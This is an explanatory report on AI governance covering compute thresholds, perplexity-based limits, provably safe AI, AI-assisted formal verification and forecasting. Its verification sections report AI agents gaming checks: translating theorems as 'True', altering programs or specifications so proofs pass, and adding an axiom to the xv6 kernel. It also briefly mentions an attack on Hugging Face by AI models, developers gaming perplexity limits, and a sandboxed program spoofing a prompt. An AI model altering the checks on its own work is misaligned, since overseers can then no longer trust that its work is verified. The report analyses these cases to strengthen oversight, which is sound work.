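None of these rules counts the computation a model uses to answer users after release. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* calls this a blind spot in the European and federal rules, because a model trained below the threshold can gain advanced capabilities by using more computation later.

The thresholds are also hard for outsiders to check, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weaker models already known to exceed that threshold, then estimated their training compute. This reverses the reasoning behind the rules, since it infers compute from capability. It works only if models with similar scores need similar amounts of compute, which became much less certain in late 2024.

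### Better models from smaller training runs

Each whole-number GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

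Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate, the training run would have used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Even the lowest total would have put GPT-4.5 over the American threshold.

The saving came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new techniques, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain performs equally well after the same $2 million of further training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and the number of operations falls with it. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold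 saving is rough and depends on the test, but it is larger than the saving Cotra had expected from six years of better algorithms.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI chose the smaller training run partly because of competition.

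Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and scaling it further would then be as expensive as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. Companies usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

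Anthropic made an exception on December 4, 2026, when McCandlish, a co-founder who had helped discover the scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes reinforcement learning, so moving work out of pretraining does not explain the low figures.

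A reply to that post fairly pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models, and that reliance on it had kept the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

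The assumption behind the rules had some basis, since compute remains essential and many of the best models still use a great deal of it. But the link between the largest training runs and the most capable models had weakened. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would be a 56-fold increase over the same period.

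### A model just under the line

A simple formula shows what the thresholds include. To process one token, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Training therefore takes about

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the European threshold but just under the American one. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.)

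If the developer then adds reinforcement learning, generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it once takes 6, for a total of 8 × 10^12 operations per token. After about 1.25 trillion tokens, the model has used another 10^25 operations and reaches the 10^26 threshold. California's law counts these operations, so the developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

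The compute used to answer users does not count towards any threshold. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, an answer of a million tokens, including the chain of thought, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. A billion such answers take 2 × 10^27, or 22 times as much as the training.

That total is a poor measure of danger, because answering a billion unrelated questions doesn't make a system more capable. Regulators have more reason to worry about how much computation one person can use on one problem. Fifty attempts of a million tokens each would take 10^20 operations, about a millionth of the training compute, and might solve a problem that a single short attempt would not.

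Distillation creates another gap. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations. A developer pretrains a smaller model, with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text (6 × 10^24) and then trains it on the solutions (0.6 × 10^24). The three steps total 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is under even the European threshold, although the smaller model has learned from one that took ten times as much compute to train. Epoch AI asked whether the larger model's training should count too. If it did, the total would be almost 10^26.

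A company that copies a competitor's model can't know how much compute was used to train the original and has little reason to report it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, that let companies imitate leading models for a fraction of the time and cost. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences cut the data these campaigns collect by 90% to 99%. Its main worry is that the copies lack safeguards as strong as the originals'. A compute threshold could miss these copies.

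### Ord's argument and the case for a first filter

In February 2025, a few months after o1's release, Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the effects of more inference compute depend on where developers use it.

If developers use compute mainly after release, capability depends on how much each user can afford. Stealing or downloading a model's parameters then matters less, since getting the best results still takes a lot of hardware. The first human-level systems would have less impact, since they might cost too much to run in large numbers. Developers could spread the work over many data centres instead of concentrating it in a few with enormous power needs. Training compute would also be a weaker guide to what a model can do, which Ord thought could derail governance by training-compute thresholds.

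If developers use the extra computation during training, the effects are harder to predict. A model can think for a long time to produce good answers, and its successor can learn to give those answers quickly. The successor can then think for a long time to produce answers for the next model to learn from. AlphaZero improved at chess in much this way. Ord thought this could lead to anything from a revival of the older kind of scaling to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make better ones.

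By October 2025, Ord had softened his claim about thresholds. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that inference scaling could "potentially undermine" measures based on them. This wording fits the evidence better, because much of the gain from reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, which the European and Californian rules include.

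Defenders of thresholds usually reply that they were only meant to be a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), before reasoning models appeared, that compute should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which precautions they need. The EU Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

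Regulators can also adjust a compute threshold. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which responds to Ord, reports that reasoning improved performance on certain science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations performs about as well as an older kind of model trained with 10^26, so lowering the threshold tenfold would make up the difference. Anthropic's new recommendation is lower by exactly that factor, though the reason McCandlish gave was better algorithms in general.

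This is a good defence of the thresholds as long as they cover too many models rather than too few. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, but nobody has to look closely at a dangerous model below it. If algorithms keep improving, the thresholds would have to keep falling, and each reduction would cover more old and unremarkable models. The problem would be worse for an international agreement that relied on monitoring large groups of chips. In the forum discussion of McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN feared that small, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough to train dangerous systems. One commenter thought this made covert projects easier than planners had assumed, while another replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.

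### A limit based on prediction

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers instead compare how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning. He reasoned, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He also proposed common limits, based on this and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for limits, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

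The measure is log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss. It is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the model's probability for each correct token. The table uses OpenAI's figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean of p), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
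|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, now at METR, and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

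Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of data. That data came from OpenAI's own code, so the curve may look different for other kinds of writing.

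Perplexity has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a developer gets the same predictions with a tenth of the compute, a limit on perplexity still applies.

Comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average penalty per token. For example, if two models each receive a total penalty of 1,200 on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average penalties are 0.92 and 0.71, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would fix this if both companies used the same test text.

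### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not capture the capability gained from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports a comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined capability score that Anthropic uses. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

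Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick, but worry about subtler ones and about honest changes in training that make perplexity hard to interpret.

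Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal it, or a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed.

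Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and had suggested combining it with other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest. If further progress in reinforcement learning needs better pretrained models, a limit on perplexity would eventually slow everything else; otherwise, it would mainly redirect the work. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that further training of existing pretrained models could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because it would give people more time and set up a standard that others could improve.

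Choosing the number is also difficult. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit there would be a precaution based on the trend, not on any known danger.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators worry about and depend less on assumptions about how a developer built the model. But a developer can assess the first two only after training the model, whereas it can work out the compute before training starts.

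## Provable safety guarantees: what survives when the AI is not a theorem prover

Limits on training compute or perplexity depend on how developers build their models. Some researchers want a safeguard that would work for any kind of AI. Before an AI system could act, someone would have to supply a mathematical proof that the action met an agreed safety standard, and a simple program would check the proof.

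Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made an ambitious version of this proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They start from the fact that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Terrorists trying to use AI to design a virus and spread it by drone would then need proofs of safety at every stage. Without them, the design program would not release the design, the DNA-synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off.

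Producing such code takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that the program meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to do most of this work while people stayed in charge of the specification.

A year later Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. The 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy. Their framework has three parts:

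- The world model is a mathematical description of what happens when the AI acts.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a proof that the AI's action satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right. When nobody can find a full proof, it may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead.

### From a proposal to an open gate

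In an invented example of how the three parts work together, an AI controls the gates of a reservoir where the water level is 8 metres.

1. Engineers write the world model. Rain and rivers raise the level by between 0.1 and 0.5 metres an hour, and the gates lower it at whatever rate the AI chooses.
2. The operator and the regulator agree on a specification, which requires the level to stay between 7 and 10 metres for the next six hours.
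3. The AI proposes letting out 0.1 metres an hour. In the wettest case that the model allows, the level reaches 8 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 10.4 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan.
4. The AI proposes 0.2 metres an hour. The level can now fall to 8 + 6 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 7.4 metres at the lowest and rise to 8 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 9.8 metres at the highest. The verifier accepts the proof, and the gates open.
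5. A monitor compares the real inflow with the model. If it exceeds 0.5 metres an hour, a simple backup controller takes over.

The proof covers every pattern of rain within the range, without any estimate of which is likely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Engineers would have to list everything a person might do and require a proof that holds in each case, but they would not have to predict what the person will do.

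If a storm raises the water by 0.7 metres an hour, the accepted plan takes the level to 11 metres. The proof is still valid, but the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proven plan works for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% an hour, this lower bound is 99.4% for six hours but only about 0.02% for a year. The real chance may be much higher, but the falling bound explains why they suggest approving an AI's plans for a limited time and then checking again.

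### What the plans assumed about the AI

Like Lean's kernel checking a proof, the verifier in the reservoir example would do the same calculation no matter who or what wrote the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call their approach "agnostic" about how developers produce the AI, which may remain impossible to interpret.

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger assumption about method. They expected neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but thought that the powerful systems people deployed would "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of networks looked too messy to verify. They expected other AI tools to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Instead, the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers deploy directly.

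The 2024 framework also assumed a particular method for writing the proofs. Formal verification had always needed a lot of expert labour, which Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to automate with a specialised AI mathematician like the one Szegedy had proposed in 2020.

They argued that such an AI would also be safer than a general one. It could only add proved facts to a library. It would know little about the world outside mathematics and computing and would learn to deal with people only about formal statements, so it would have few opportunities to seek power. If it wrote the proofs for everyone else's systems, people could get the benefits of a very capable AI without having to trust one that acts in the world.

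This is a good argument, but it applies to a system that nobody turned out to need. General-purpose models learned to write formal proofs, and these same models know about people, run commands and use the internet. AI became able to write the proofs, as forecast, but through a method that lacks the safety advantage.

### How ARIA changed its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme originally had three parts:

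- Scaffolding: a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- Machine learning: teams that would develop AI systems specialised in using the platform.
- Applications: demonstrations in areas where safety matters, such as energy grids.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen, because he had come to expect that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default".

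Ammann, the programme's next director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that the £18 million ARIA had set aside for machine learning went to the platform, which now has to serve large numbers of general-purpose AI agents. She also gave a political reason. The original plan aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", like the verifier that controlled the reservoir gates. Ammann considered timely agreement less likely than before, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

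ARIA's change of plan is a rare case in which people noticed that an assumption about the method had failed and redirected the funding. The work on specifications and proof checking was as useful with general models as with specialised ones, so ARIA could keep and expand it. But the new plan also makes an assumption about the AI. Ammann writes that how much the agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

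### What a proof costs

For decades the main objection to verified software was the amount of work it took. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to Lean's kernel, which checks proofs.) According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the team verified 7,500 lines of C code with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. But Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 held up against sustained attack by expert testers in a US defence programme, even on a manned helicopter.

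In 2026 two researchers at MIT verified another kernel, the small teaching system xv6, with the help of AI agents (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean version of a compiler that had been verified by hand years earlier.

| Project | What people verified | Size of the formal development | Effort |
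|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, by hand | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | About 25 person-years, including design and coding |
| xv6 kernel, with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| CompCert compiler, first version, by hand | A compiler for C | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years over five years |
| CompCert port to Lean, with AI agents | A later version of the compiler | 149,038 lines to translate | About six weeks for one expert |

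If both MIT researchers worked every day, the xv6 proof took them about seven person-months. Comparing this with seL4's 25 person-years overstates the effort the AI saved, because the seL4 figure includes designing and writing the system and inventing new tools, while xv6 already existed. The two proofs also establish different properties. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program down to its bytes, with several processors running at once, but it shows only that certain bad things never happen. It doesn't show that the system will ever produce any output, or that one program can't leak data to another. The CompCert port is easier to interpret, but it is a translation of an existing proof.

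Even so, the saving is large, and it extends to maintenance. Recompiling xv6 after a small change can move instructions and addresses throughout the program. Few people would want to repair 1.6 million lines of proof each time, but the agents did it in a few hours. The proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, nine times seL4's ratio, which matters less when people don't have to write or read them.

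Broader tests show how recently this became possible. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models, which had to write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. The models had five attempts at most of the tasks. Two of the three languages used, Dafny and Verus, come with solvers that find much of the proof automatically.

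| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Bursuc and colleagues thought Lean did worst mainly because the models had learned it from mathematics rather than from programs. They also found rapid progress on an older Dafny test, where models only had to add the proof to a finished program. The best model's score rose from 68% to 89% in little over a year, or to 96% if a problem counted as solved when any model solved it.

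These figures are already out of date. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 theorems in a collection where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. By October, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), several established tests of formal reasoning were close to saturation. Writing the proof is becoming the easy part of verifying moderately sized software.

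### A sorting program that sorts nothing

The specification is now more likely to go wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that "the output is in order". An AI could answer with this Lean code:

`def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []`

`theorem in_order (xs : List Nat) : (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil`

The program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The theorem is that each number in the output is no larger than any number after it, which is true because the output contains no numbers. Lean accepts the proof. Stricter specifications rule out this program but allow other wrong ones, as the list 3, 1, 2 shows.

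| Specification | Output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, with as many numbers as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, and every number in the output also occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | 1, 2, 3 only |

The last version defines the answer correctly but sets no requirement for speed. A program that tried every possible order until it found the sorted one would also satisfy it, and with 20 numbers that could take about 77 years at a billion orders a second.

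Weak specifications of this kind are common. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026), AI made three attempts at writing a program for each of 16 tasks. When the specifications were incomplete, 42 of the 48 attempts passed the verifier, but only 14 did what people had intended. With the intended specifications, 44 succeeded.

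Large projects have had the same trouble. Early in the CompCert port, the agents translated 1,091 theorem statements as `True`, which Lean accepts with a one-word proof. The code still compiled. Other agents found the errors by comparing the translation with the original, before anyone built further proofs on the faulty statements.

The xv6 project had a theorem that the file system would survive a power cut. Late in the work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether the remaining tasks were finished, expecting a yes. The agent replied that the work on this theorem was not. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover a disk that a crash had left half-written. An agent had recorded the problem earlier in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

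Some errors come from the AI changing the task. In one test in *VeriContest* (2026), models received a program and its specification and had to add only a proof. Changes to the program or specification made up 36% of GPT-5.5's errors and 29% of Claude Opus 4.7's. An agent working on xv6 couldn't finish a proof because of a bug it hadn't noticed, and it ended up altering the kernel and adding an axiom. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since changing the statement is often the shortest way to get a proof accepted. The remedy, as with Lean proofs in mathematics, is to keep the intended statement in a separate file that the AI can't change.

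Another good defence Kaashoek and Zeldovich used was to rely mainly on one short theorem about what a person sees on the screen. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Thousands of intermediate specifications lie between this theorem and the code, but people don't have to trust them all, because a serious mistake in one would usually make the final proof fail. Other researchers test the specification separately. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the verifier accepts the program and the AI's specification also covers a list of requirements written by people.

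### Can anyone specify the physical world?

Critics of provable safety doubt that anyone can write the right specification for an AI that acts in the physical world, as people eventually can for a sorting program. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules. Even with such rules, it adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the reservoir example, a faulty gauge might read 8 metres when the water stands at 9. The approved plan could then raise the level to 10.8 metres, even though the rain stayed within the expected range. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world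 model safe, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates.

An earlier sceptic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, thought a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, according to *On Controllability of AI* (2020). This objection is weaker because engineers seldom work near the limits of known physics. A more practical danger is a model that leaves out physics people already understand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

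They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which gives a weaker guarantee but avoids overstating what is known. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need reliable predictions about the world, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least lets others examine them.

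The last answer gives a convincing reason to write models down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate enough for a guarantee. The argument about dangerous AI has a gap, because an AI's predictions may be good without being in a form that people can read or use in a proof. A proof of safety also has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

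Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is vague and some cases are disputed, and that any measurable proxy may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for the proxy. They hope AI will help by proposing and criticising specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. That should help with oversights like the empty list, but it won't settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

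In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter who wrote of "Max and my approach", apparently Omohundro, replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, as programmers already do when they avoid code that nobody could analyse, and so don't have to verify the world as they find it. The same commenter looked forward to AI that could prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and predicted this would "open the floodgates" for applications to safety. Another commenter, who strongly favoured proof-carrying code, still found the proposals for the physical world wildly unrealistic.

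Both sides have a point, as an example from biology shows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the proof has to show that the software compares each order with the list and rejects any matches. Proving that every accepted order is harmless would require a model of how molecules cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that biological proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that, but better theorem proving alone won't provide the missing biological knowledge.

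### Actions that have no theorem

Verification-based oversight depends much less on the AI's method than most safety plans do, but it does depend on what the AI produces. People can describe theorems, compilers and encryption software exactly. If they write the description themselves and keep the AI from changing it, a checker can accept the AI's work even if nobody understands or trusts the AI.

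In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, however, the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world. A theorem prover would fit this arrangement easily, but today's general agents read documents, write messages, run code and operate other people's software, often many times in a single task. If an agent were finding a new supplier for a small company, people could formally specify that its code never accesses files outside one folder and that no payment exceeds £500, and a verifier could prove that both hold. Nobody has a formal specification for an honest email or a sensible choice of supplier. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and a rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read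 its beliefs.

Restricting an AI to what a verifier can approve would remove most of what makes a general agent useful. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but thought that building it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would address this with a worldwide standard under which powerful chips would run only approved code. The problem would then be diplomatic rather than mathematical, and ARIA has already lowered its expectations for diplomacy. For emails and advice, overseers therefore have to rely on tests, human judgement and whatever they can learn from the AI's readable reasoning.

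Even when nobody can verify an AI's actions, verification can still protect the systems around it. ARIA's new projects include work on containing AI agents, and Dalrymple's favourite early application was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This kind of barrier doesn't require a model of what the AI will do, because the proof can cover every possible program on the other side.

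The sandbox in the xv6 kernel is a small example. Users can run an unknown program in this restricted mode, and the proof covers any sequence of instructions the program might contain. The program can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change files only through access it was given at the start. These guarantees would hold for a language model, a search program or a design nobody has thought of yet, as long as the hardware behaves as modeled. But the program can still write to the screen, and until the machine restarts, the theorem doesn't limit what it displays. It could imitate the system's prompt perfectly and wait for the user to type something.

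## Can the method be forecast, and how to plan when it cannot

Few safeguards work against every possible program, so most safety plans depend on some guess about how AI will work. Two forecasts suggest such a guess can be fairly accurate, at least in outline.

### Two forecasts that got much of the method right

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that researchers would not need a separate invention for each mental ability. Once they had a network design that worked at any size, they could train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour would emerge. His main evidence was OpenAI's newly announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. He had expected the gains from size to be running out by about 100 billion parameters, but they weren't. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples, which nobody had designed it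 to do.

He also explained why better text prediction should lead to reasoning. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect the name with the pronoun gives "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds 1 bit to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character. So once a model has learned spelling and grammar, its remaining gains are small and come from learning things like who a pronoun refers to or how a freezer affects ice cream. People, at about 0.7 bits per character, still predicted text much better than models did.

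Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of "AI 2027", published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened as described. The table covers the main claims Kokotajlo and Gwern made about method, plus Gwern's doubt that others would adopt it.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
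| Gwern: larger networks gain new abilities without a new design for each | Mostly right, though much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning |
| Gwern: a huge model of text and video might become the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, such as coding | Roughly right, but his example was MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans by tree search |
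| Gwern: few organisations will change course, so an arms race is unlikely | Wrong after ChatGPT |
| Kokotajlo: developers fine-tune large models into chatbots (2022) | Right |
| Kokotajlo: models write notes to themselves, but this still works poorly (2024) | Right about the method, but o1 made it work well that September |
| Kokotajlo: making models run longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger (2025) | Right |
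| Kokotajlo: reinforcement learning on games such as Diplomacy turns models into agents (2025–26) | Right about reinforcement learning, wrong about games |

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to grade his own predictions. Kokotajlo had expected research on game-playing agents to merge with research on language models. The two did merge, but he called the story about games "totally wrong" because developers had trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

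Both men predicted the general direction better than the details. How much the errors in detail matter depends on the plan. Someone who believed Kokotajlo in 2021 could have started preparing to monitor models' written reasoning three years before o1, and his mistake about games would have done no harm. The same mistake would have misled someone who was preparing to inspect the environments in which agents train.

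### The same evidence, read differently

Both forecasts could have been made from public information. OpenAI had published its scaling curves and the GPT-3 results. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at existing technology, asked what the obvious next step was, and taken model sizes from trends in Ajeya Cotra's work. Gwern wrote in an online discussion that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted one particular theory of scaling.

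Most people didn't accept the argument for scaling. According to Gwern, DeepMind had the money, staff and hardware to build something like GPT-3 but believed that researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, as if copying a brain module by module. The post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* sets out the argument carefully and rejects it. It predicts that bigger models will produce wonderful new things but remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that they won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't.

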